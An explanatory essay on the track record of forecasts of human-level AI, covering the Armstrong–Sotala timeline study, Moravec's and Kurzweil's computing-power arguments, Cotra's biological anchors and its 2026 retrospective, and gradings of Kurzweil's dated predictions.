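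John McCarthy, who named the field, had become even more cautious. He reportedly founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By April 1972 he thought it might take five years or five hundred, because some fundamental discoveries were still missing. Hardly any outcome could contradict such a wide range, but it reflected what anyone knew more accurately than Good's plus or minus ten years.

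Michie also understood which abilities would be hard. A computer could guide a spacecraft to the Moon and back, he wrote, because equations described everything it would meet. A trip to the tobacconist was much harder, since the stairs might be blocked or the door locked. People underestimate such tasks because they have practised them all their lives, and in this sense "every man is a Grandmaster". AI models in 2026 still make most of their mistakes on easy questions in visual perception, which fits Michie's view.

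After that, researchers rarely published forecasts of human-level AI. Muehlhauser found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders. Even then, senior researchers who remembered the 1960s held a panel in 1984 to warn that high expectations could lead to an "AI winter".

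### Dreyfus and the critics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the optimists before their forecasts came due. In his 1965 report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that AI programs had early successes on simple tasks and then stalled. He attributed this to the programs' reliance on explicit rules and on searching through possibilities. People, in his view, notice what matters in a situation without checking every alternative, and use context to understand ambiguous sentences.

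Much of this proved correct. A year later, an official committee found no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In the 1970s researchers found that methods that worked on carefully simplified problems failed on larger ones. Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus unconvincing but, after reading the report, judged the criticisms largely correct "for roughly the right reasons". Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) also made Dreyfus one of the five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, and Muehlhauser counts them among those who found the criticisms impressive in hindsight.

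Dreyfus was less careful about the scope of the argument. He often wrote that a task was impossible for a "digital computer", although other passages make clear that he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time. Taken literally, the broader claim is false, because neural networks on digital computers now translate languages and recognise patterns, which they learn from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Even the narrower claim fails for chess, where a program that relied mostly on search eventually beat the world champion. Dreyfus was right that the methods of 1965 would not lead to human-level AI in the time Simon expected, but he gave no dates of his own, and his argument could not be used to predict when better methods would arrive.

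The good critic is also easier to pick out now than he was then. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that a theorem by Kurt Gödel about the limits of formal systems ruled out machine intelligence. He never explained why it would not also rule out intelligent brains. A reader in the 1960s who trusted critics in general would have accepted this argument along with Dreyfus's.

### A study of 95 timelines

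*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of such forecasts as a group. It draws on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had collected from the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. He did not adjust the dates of forecasts about superintelligent or slightly subhuman machines, so the collection mixes several definitions of human-level AI.

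Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular explanations for the dates forecasters give for human-level AI. The first is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected this explanation. The second is that forecasters always put AI 15 to 25 years away, close enough to be interesting but far enough that their careers will not suffer. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead.

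Armstrong and Sotala called this cluster weak evidence, and it also has an innocent explanation. Most of the predictions were made in the decade or two before the study. If many people in 2010 had good reasons to expect AI in about 2030, their forecasts would form the same cluster.

The study's better-known finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable forecasts, came from a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster reached the prediction, where "expert authority" was one of eight methods. An AI researcher who gave a detailed argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and Ray Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was among the "experts".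 Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

When Armstrong compared the groups again, 54% of researchers working specifically on general AI gave dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers, 47% of futurists and 13% of everyone else. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection with 65 predictions, after the group removed duplicates, survey averages and repeated forecasts by the same person, and added some that were missing. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median date of 2033 for researchers on general AI, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people outside AI and futurism. Experts and others did give different dates, but some of these groups had only six members, and the difference does not show which group is more accurate.

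Muehlhauser's objection applies even to the cleaned data. About 70% of the 65 forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. MIRI had paid for the search for forecasts and had created LessWrong, the website where the interviewer published most of those interviews. People with other contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts. Any pattern in this collection may therefore be specific to one social network.

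### Whether past failure counts against today's forecasts

Sceptics often argue that people should discount today's forecasts of human-level AI because they are of the same kind as past forecasts, which failed.

Although the famous forecasts failed, only 15 of the 95 timelines had failed by 2012, because most of the dates were still in the future. The failures are also a biased sample, since short forecasts come due first. Suppose three people in 1990 had forecast human-level AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2012 the two shortest forecasts would have failed and the longest would still be open. Averaging only the failed forecasts would give a wait of 15 years, when the average of all three was 20.

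Armstrong and Sotala overlooked this effect. They saw that the failed forecasts resembled the whole collection and concluded that recent ones probably had similar faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that the failed forecasts should have had shorter timelines than the rest. If they did not, recent forecasters must have given fewer long timelines than earlier ones, which is evidence that the two groups were different.

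Forecasts made before and after 2000 predicted similar waits for human-level AI, but public forecasts made before 1980 were more optimistic. AI Impacts found that all six of these early forecasts in its data predicted waits shorter than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). The larger 1972 poll, however, was no more optimistic than modern surveys. Forecasters still lack the repeated practice with quick feedback that usually makes experts accurate.

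The evidence available to forecasters has changed greatly since the 1960s. In 1961 Minsky could say that an IBM 704 with more memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, although he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast. Early forecasters had to guess how far programs that solved toy problems were from a general intelligence that nobody could describe in detail. Forecasters in 2026 can test systems that already do much of what the early forecasts described, and can list many of the remaining failures. They could still repeat the mistake people made about chess, because a model that proves theorems may lack some ordinary ability that matters. But they have much less left to guess, so the comparison with the 1960s is weak.

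Some discount is still reasonable, and a simple model can roughly estimate its size. Suppose human-level AI has the same chance of arriving every year, about 3.4%, so that the median wait is always twenty years. A forecaster who believes this can say "twenty years" in 1960 and again in 1980 without contradiction. But the chance of getting from 1960 to 2026 without human-level AI would then be 0.5^(66/20), or about 10%, compared with 63% if the median wait were a hundred years. The 66 years without it therefore favour the slower rate by about six to one.

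That is a reason for caution, but it comes only from the passage of time. Evidence that is six times as likely if AI is close as if it is far off would cancel it, and the progress of the 2020s may well be such evidence. The model also assumes, implausibly, that the chance stays the same however good the machines become.

Multiplying every modern forecast by the factor of 4 from Simon's chess prediction would be much too harsh, because people remember that prediction for how badly it failed. Correcting for the difference between public statements and surveys is more useful. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, probably because people with exciting views are keener to publish them. Optimists may also be more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts nevertheless considers AI predictions "potentially fairly informative", though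 less reliable than many other kinds.

Armstrong and Sotala recommended much greater uncertainty about any AI timeline, and this advice is still sound despite the errors in their study. But greater uncertainty makes early dates more likely as well as late ones. They used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needed new insight and whose solution nobody could sensibly date. They added that its age suggested it was probably not about to be solved, but it was proved fourteen years later with the help of AI.

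## Forecasts about AI drawn from computing power

The forecasters of the 1960s mostly guessed how long human-level AI would take, while others calculated a date from the speed of computers. Their argument assumes that the human brain performs some number of operations per second, that computers will offer that speed at an affordable price by a certain year, and that adequate software will follow. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known versions of this argument. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy asked instead how much computation it would take to train an AI system.

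### How fast the brain computes

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina checks about a million points for edges and movement, ten times per second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes

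1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which puts the brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second).

The multiplication by 100,000 is the weak step, since it assumes that the rest of the brain computes as much per unit of volume as the retina does. Moravec's estimate rose a hundredfold in about 25 years because he changed his method, a history he described in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in brains and circuits and got 10¹². For his 1988 book *Mind Children* he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

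Moravec looked to chess for support for his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine a position, so it would have to run about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second to match Deep Blue, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Since Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, the estimate is right if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec found this plausible but had no independent evidence for the fraction. If it were one three-thousandth, the same reasoning would give an estimate a hundred times as high.

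In Edge's *The Singularity*, a talk from the early 2000s, Kurzweil gave a higher estimate for the brain, 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second. He assumed that all of its hundred trillion connections work at once, each doing 200 calculations per second. Cotra's central estimate, 10¹⁵, lies between the two.

These figures are partly estimates of different things. Moravec counted the instructions an efficient program would need to do the work of large groups of neurons, and thought his figure was probably too low for simulating each neuron individually. Kurzweil counted activity at every connection between neurons. Nobody has yet built a machine that reproduces everything a brain does, so nobody can say which figure is closest.

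Kurzweil argued that uncertainty about the brain's complexity hardly mattered. At a public discussion published as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied that an error of a factor of a thousand would add only nine years to his forecast, and a factor of a billion 26 years. But this assumes that computing power doubles every ten or eleven months. If it doubled every 2.46 years, as Epoch AI found for graphics processors up to 2021, the same errors would add about 25 and 74 years.

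### Whether affordable computers reached that speed

| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1988) | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer | About 2020–2030 | Reached by 2016 |
| Moravec (1998) | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | Before 2030 | Roughly reached by 2025 |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | About 2020 | Missed by a wide margin |
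| Kurzweil (2005) | About 10¹⁶ | Supercomputer | By 2010 | Reached in 2011 |

Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card went on sale in 2025 for $999. According to Nvidia's specifications, it does about 56 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers and over 100 trillion on 16-bit numbers, which are precise enough for neural networks. The $1,000 in Moravec's 1998 forecast equals nearly $2,000 in 2025, enough to buy the rest of the computer as well. The card reaches these speeds only on parallel work, so the forecast was right for neural networks but wrong for programs that must run in sequence.

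Moravec's forecast of "before 2030" could hold even if computing power per dollar grew more slowly than he expected. It had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s, and he suspected that the doubling time would keep shrinking. In *Rise of the Robots*, he mentioned a new $1,600 laptop that managed more than 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS from there takes between 17 and 18 doublings. At one a year, they would have been complete by about 2017, and at one every 18 months, by about 2025. He also wrongly expected devices that exploit the wave nature of electrons to start replacing ordinary transistors within about a decade.

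Kurzweil's forecast for personal computers was clearly wrong. A typical $700 graphics card of 2020 did about 30 trillion 32-bit operations per second, hundreds of times below his forecast. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) had repeated the date of around 2020 and the price of about $1,000. Nvidia's largest AI chips of 2025 exceed 10¹⁶ operations per second on 4-bit numbers, but they cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

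Moravec was wrong to argue that human-like machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000. He thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to develop one artificial human when there were millions of inexpensive real ones. Companies in the 2020s spent much more than $20 million on training a single model, because they could sell its services to millions of people. Moravec had described this mechanism in the same paper, where he imagined large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, that would learn a skill once and copy it to every robot. He did not see that copying would also justify a very expensive first machine.

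### Whether software followed

Kurzweil acknowledged that the software premise was the controversial one. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, believed that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that AI lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec recalled the joke that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

Moravec replied that AI had never had a fair test. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became a hundred thousand times as powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Early AI laboratories had owned some of the largest computers of their day, but as funding fell and the number of research groups grew, laboratories bought cheaper machines of the same speed. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, and long-stalled abilities began to improve. At 10 MIPS, programs could read most printed text using rules that programmers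 had written for the shapes of letters. Above 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Robots began to follow roads at about 100 MIPS.

Researchers also improved their methods during those years, so this history can't separate the two causes. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is better evidence. According to Epoch AI, researchers had proposed many deep learning designs decades earlier, but these became competitive only when more computing power was available. McCarthy's view fits this record poorly. But "software will follow" is a weak claim unless the forecaster says how long it will take. Moravec expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence only by 2050, at least twenty years after the hardware would be cheap enough, and in 2026 that forecast looks too cautious.

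Kurzweil allowed about nine years. The publisher's note in *The Singularity is Nearer* traces his date of 2029 for human-level AI to his books of 1999 and 2005. The 2005 book partly specifies how to judge the forecast, saying that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person through conversation. Kurzweil did not say there how long the conversation would last or how expert the judges would be, and a few minutes with casual judges is much easier to pass than several hours with specialists.

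Kurzweil's 2029 date is still open, and it looks far more plausible in 2026 than it did in 2005. If a machine passes a demanding Turing test by then, he will have been right about the date and the growth of computing. His prediction about where the software would come from has already failed. He expected better brain scanning to give scientists a detailed understanding of every region of the brain within two decades, and engineers to use it to build software models of intelligence by the mid-2020s. Neuroscientists have no such understanding, and companies built their AI systems by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data.

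### Cotra's biological anchors

A brain's running speed can be used to estimate how fast a computer must be to run a finished program, but it is little help in estimating what it takes to produce the program, which for a neural network means training. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI stands for transformative AI), Cotra (2020) therefore estimated the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, needed to train a "transformative model", defined as one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition concerns effects on the world, a machine could meet some definitions of human-level AI without meeting Cotra's.

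Her main formula multiplies three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much as a person takes in during one second. Cotra's central value was 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she thought the designs of 2020 were less efficient than the brain. H is the horizon length, roughly the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. N is the number of horizons in the training data. It grows with the number of parameters (the network's adjustable values), which Cotra expected to be about 3 × 10¹⁴. With a horizon of 30 subjective seconds and one horizon per parameter, training takes 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10³² FLOP.

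Horizon length was her largest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that learns to run a company might have to wait years. Cotra split the neural-network estimate into three ranges and added three other comparisons with biology:

| Anchor | What training must match | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
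| Short horizon | A network with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A network with feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A network with feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

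The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all of these were too low. Cotra then forecast when a project could afford the computation. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every 2 to 3.5 years. She also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that spending would then double about every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the largest economy. The model gave about an 8% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra gave 2050 as her median date for transformative AI.

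### What the 2026 retrospective found

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He relied on John Crox's 2025 comparison of Epoch AI data with Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Spending and computation per dollar grew at close to the forecast rates. Companies also trained each model for longer, which neither Cotra nor Davidson had included. The large error was in algorithmic progress, the reduction over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Cotra had assumed efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but the later data showed 200%.

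Algorithms became three times as efficient each year, instead of the expected 1.3 times, and developers had 3.6 times as much computation each year. Together these made effective computation, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, grow 10.7-fold a year. Alexander estimated that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply growth of only about 2.4-fold a year (1.32 for prices × 1.41 for spending × 1.3 for algorithms).

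Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition programs dating from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed about 44 times less computation to match the oldest, so the computation required had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Cotra lowered this rate to 1.3 because researchers could aim directly at a narrow test, whereas a transformative model might need progress on several problems at once. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0, and the difference between the study's 1.7 and 3.0 accounts for the rest.

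Alexander's explanation is that image recognition was an easy task with little room left for improvement, while progress at the frontier of AI was faster. That is probably only part of the reason. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* cites a December 2022 estimate by Epoch AI that the computation needed had halved every nine months. That estimate was also for image recognition, so the method of measurement matters as well as the task.

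Later estimates for language models mostly agree with the faster rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, with halving times of six to eight months, or roughly three- to fourfold progress a year. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives a best guess of fourfold a year, based on very few data points from successive versions of one family of models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for tenfold or more, but includes better training data as well as better algorithms.

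*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives the highest figure, but it measures only how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model's performance falls. Reasoning models, which do extra computation each time they answer a question, complicate all these estimates. A developer can use less computation in training and more each time someone uses the model, so training computation alone no longer measures how much computation an ability requires. Cotra's 30% was clearly too low, but nobody knows the true figure precisely.

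### How one growth rate moves the date

Growth compounds, so a modest error in the yearly rate becomes very large. After five years, algorithms that improve 1.3-fold a year are 3.7 times as efficient (1.3⁵), while those that improve threefold a year are 243 times as efficient (3⁵). If the faster rate is correct, a forecast that assumes the slower one is wrong by a factor of 65 after five years and more than 4,000 after ten.

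The largest model of 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Effective computation would have to grow by a factor of 3 × 10¹¹ to reach the medium-horizon estimate of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. If it grows g-fold each year, the wait until arrival is log(3 × 10¹¹) / log g years.

| Assumptions | Growth in computation | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates for after 2025 | 1.9 × | 1.3 × | 30 years | 2050 |
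| Measured rate for algorithms only | 1.9 × | 3.0 × | 15 years | 2035 |
| Measured rate for computation only | 3.6 × | 1.3 × | 17 years | 2037 |
| Measured rates for both | 3.6 × | 3.0 × | 11 years | 2031 |

Correcting only Cotra's error about algorithms brings the date forward by fifteen years. Crox put the newer data into Davidson's full model and got 2030. The table is cruder than that model because it applies one rate throughout, whereas Cotra expected spending to rise quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. Her forecast of computation up to 2025 was therefore better than the first row suggests. The third row shows that her expected slowdown after 2025 matters almost as much as the error about algorithms. If computation keeps growing fast, Alexander's verdict that she was close on spending will apply only to the early years.

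Hadshar got an even later date by putting the median forecasts of 31 or 32 superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, into Cotra's model. The superforecasters expected computation to get cheaper more slowly and spending to double only every 8.4 years, which moved the median date from 2050 to about 2090. They had forecast that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, but Epoch AI estimated that companies had already spent more than that on a run by 2023.

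None of this confirms the anchors themselves. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since mid-2020, the same training would have taken at least 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, slightly above the central estimate for the lifetime anchor. Grok-3 did not have an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, which counts against that anchor. But Cotra had little trust in the lifetime anchor, and the anchors to which she gave most of the weight remain untested.

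Critics had noticed some of the weaknesses early. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model, though elaborate, depended on only one or two parameters, especially whether Moore's law would continue, and mentioned in passing that there was little evidence on algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for uncertain quantities such as algorithmic efficiency. If Cotra had used a wide range for algorithmic progress, the model would have given early dates a probability higher than 8%.

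Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method because he expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander sees no such change so far, but he accepts part of Yudkowsky's argument. AI could arrive before 2050 either because deep learning succeeds quickly or because people find something better, so a model that considers only deep learning would tend to give dates that are too late.

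A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that if Cotra had felt social pressure to arrive at a reasonable-sounding date, she might have adjusted some other input to keep it, even with the right figure for algorithms. Readers can't rule this out from the published model. But because she wrote down each assumption, others could find the faulty one and recalculate, which nobody can do with Minsky's or Simon's predictions.

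### Forecasts that computing limits would halt AI

The same dependence on computing power led other people to expect AI to stall. In 2018 OpenAI's *AI and Compute* reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is about an 11.5-fold increase each year. OpenAI thought the trend might well continue for a while and urged people to prepare for much more capable systems. Sceptics pointed out that nobody could afford such growth for long.

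The 3.4-month doubling trend did not last. Epoch AI found evidence that it was already breaking down when OpenAI published it, and Hadshar cites a longer doubling time of about six months from later data. If training compute had doubled every 3.4 months after GPT-3 in mid-2020, the largest training run by February 2025 would have used 90,000 times as much compute as GPT-3. Grok-3, the largest at the time, used a few thousand times as much. The sceptics were right about the 3.4-month trend, but they would have been wrong to expect growth to stop, because compute still grew more than fourfold a year.

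In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues studied more than a thousand papers and found that progress in areas such as image recognition and translation depended heavily on more computation. They calculated that cutting the error rate on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, from 11.5% to 5% would cost about $100 billion. They concluded that progress along those lines was becoming "economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable" and that further progress would have to come from much more efficient methods.

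The conclusion depended on a condition that developers largely met. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a $100 billion calculation would cost about $400 million after five years (100 billion / 243), even before chips get cheaper. The threefold rate is for language models, so this is only an illustration. Researchers had cut the ImageNet error to about 9% by 2022, still well above 5%, but by then they cared more about language models. The forecast also underestimated what companies would pay. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

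Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in a report also called *AI and Compute*, argued that the 3.4-month trend would break within two or three years at most, if it had not already, mainly because of cost but also because of the supply of chips and the difficulty of engineering such large systems. The arithmetic supports their argument about cost. If a training run cost $5 million in 2020 and chips gave a third more performance per dollar each year, a single run in 2026 would have cost about $2 trillion had the trend continued.

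The report concluded that AI could not rely on computing power alone over the following decade and would need better algorithms. That was roughly right, although increasing computation three- to fourfold a year turned out to be affordable and continued to account for much of the progress. Read as a forecast that AI would stall, the report had proved wrong by 2026.

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that the newest models at leading companies were improving less than their developers had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had championed larger training runs, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict the text in a huge collection. The companies could still afford larger runs, but each one seemed to bring a smaller benefit.

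Developers had already begun to add computation elsewhere. In September 2024 OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a reasoning model. To build such a model, developers have it attempt many problems with checkable answers, and adjust it to favour the steps that led to correct answers. The finished model writes out its working at length before it answers, so users can get better answers by paying for more computation. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the Chinese company DeepSeek soon matched o1 with its own model, R1, presumably at a fraction of the development cost.

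Epoch AI (2026) reported that AI's abilities, as measured by leading benchmarks, improved faster in 2025, partly because of reasoning models. OpenAI and Anthropic had said early that year that they could not keep expanding training for these models at the same rate, but progress continued. The reports of 2024 may have been accurate about pre-training at the time. As forecasts about AI, they failed for the same reason as many early predictions of the end of Moore's law, which was that they assumed the whole field would stall when one method reached its limit.

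In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that larger training runs, with more data and power, consistently led to better performance. The capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

The argument from cost could still prove right. The top AI companies have expanded partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, and once they hold most of those chips, their computation can grow only as fast as total chip production. If growth in their computation fell from 3.6-fold to 2.6-fold a year while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a thousandfold gain in effective computation would take 3.4 years instead of 2.9. The delay would be longer if improving the algorithms also requires more computation for experiments.

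### Whether slower chips delayed AI

Alexander wrote that AI seemed on track to reach human level before Moore's law broke down, so the law "didn't end up mattering very much". But Moore's 1975 version of the law no longer described chips by the early 2020s. AI kept advancing anyway, because companies spent more and improved their chips and algorithms.

Any estimate of a delay depends on how fast chips would otherwise have improved. Performance per dollar rose roughly 470-fold between 2007 and 2025. Doubling every two years would have given a 512-fold rise, so by that standard AI hardware hardly fell behind. The yearly doubling that Moravec and Kurzweil reported around 2000 would have given about 560 times the actual rise. When effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year, developers make up that factor in about 2.7 years (log 560 / log 10.7).

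A fairer comparison keeps the gains from specialised designs and changes only the growth in transistors per dollar, returning it to the old rate of doubling every two years. Between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its GB300 of 2025, the number of transistors rose 14-fold and the price 5.5-fold, so a dollar bought about 2.5 times as many. At the old rate, it would have bought about 23 times as many. Making up that ninefold shortfall would take about eleven months at the recent pace. Nvidia's profit margins explain some of the shortfall, so slower silicon scaling accounts for less than eleven months.

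These calculations support a delay of between almost nothing and about three years, assuming that spending and algorithms would have developed in the same way, which is uncertain. Faster chips in the 2000s could have let researchers discover the value of large neural networks sooner. But if single cores had kept getting faster, programmers would have had less reason to learn to use the parallel processors that now run those networks. Moravec's history of AI also shows that cheap computing does not automatically reach AI researchers, since they used machines of about 1 MIPS for thirty years while the rest of the industry moved to faster ones.

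## Lists of dated predictions and who grades them

Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI is one of hundreds of dated predictions in his books. A long list is better evidence about a forecaster than a single date, but graders have to decide how many predictions a text contains, what each one means and how accurate it must be to count as correct. Graders who disagree on these points can give the same list very different scores.

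### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicts what the world would be like in 2009, 2019 and later years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He therefore rated 86% of them entirely or essentially correct. In another count, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he had found only 108 predictions in the same book and put 94% of them in those two classes.

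Stuart Armstrong, who had studied AI timelines with Sotala, recruited volunteers to grade the same predictions for *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). He split the predictions into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated as many as they liked on a five-point scale from true to false. One rated all 172 and another only ten. A second group, on the volunteering website Youtopia, rated almost the same list but could choose which statements to rate.

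| Grader | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false | Partly true or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil (2010) | 147 | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Nine volunteers (2013) | 172 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Youtopia volunteers (2013) | 171 | 30% | 57% | 13% |

Deadlines explain little of the gap between Kurzweil's score for himself and the volunteers' scores. Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it would probably come true within a year or two, and without those 12 predictions his score would still be 78%. The volunteers also allowed for delays. According to *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, Armstrong told them to accept anything that had come true by the end of 2011, not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt, and not to mark down trivial ones.

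Most of the gap must therefore come from how the graders interpreted the wording. Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would not have keyboards. He marked this correct because he counted music players, cameras and phones as computers, while a critic who was thinking of laptops marked it false. The context supports Kurzweil's reading, since the passage is about devices that make phone calls, access the web and give directions. But that description fits phones much better than cameras and music players.

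Graders also disagreed about the prediction that "cables are disappearing" and that computer components would communicate by short-range wireless. Kurzweil marked it correct because wireless devices were spreading. Armstrong, whose own desk was full of cables, called it weakly true. Others called it false after checking the components Kurzweil had listed and finding that most mice, printers and displays still had wires. "Disappearing" can describe either a trend or a nearly finished change, so each verdict is defensible.

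Kurzweil's grade is harder to defend for his prediction that people would create most text by dictating to a computer. He marked it partially correct because dictation apps had just become popular, though he conceded that people did not dictate most text.

Kurzweil complained that critics picked out his few failures and ignored the rest. The complaint is fair, and grading the whole list answers it. The volunteers may have been unaware of some new products, and Armstrong graded slightly more generously when he assessed ten predictions himself, marking five true, four false and one impossible to classify. But none of these outside gradings came close to the 86% Kurzweil gave himself.

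The 2019 predictions did worse. Armstrong split them into 105 statements and recruited 34 graders. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) that the graders marked statements false 52% of the time, and that false or weakly false grades outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. The graders were unanimous on only five statements, all about virtual reality, and judged all five false. They disagreed most about whether a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue", a judgment that depends on which students the grader has in mind.

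Some readers think Kurzweil was right about the direction and wrong only about the speed. Future gradings could test this. Most of the 2019 list should be true by 2029 if everything is running ten years late, or by 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he expected. The list's score is likely to improve somewhat in any case, because many of the statements would stay true once they became true.

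### Forecasters who publish their own grades

Like Kurzweil, the futurist Andy Hines gave himself high marks. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, he judged 66% of a set of forecasts for 2025 correct and another 22% essentially correct. But self-grading doesn't have to be generous, especially if the forecaster wrote down a clear test in advance.

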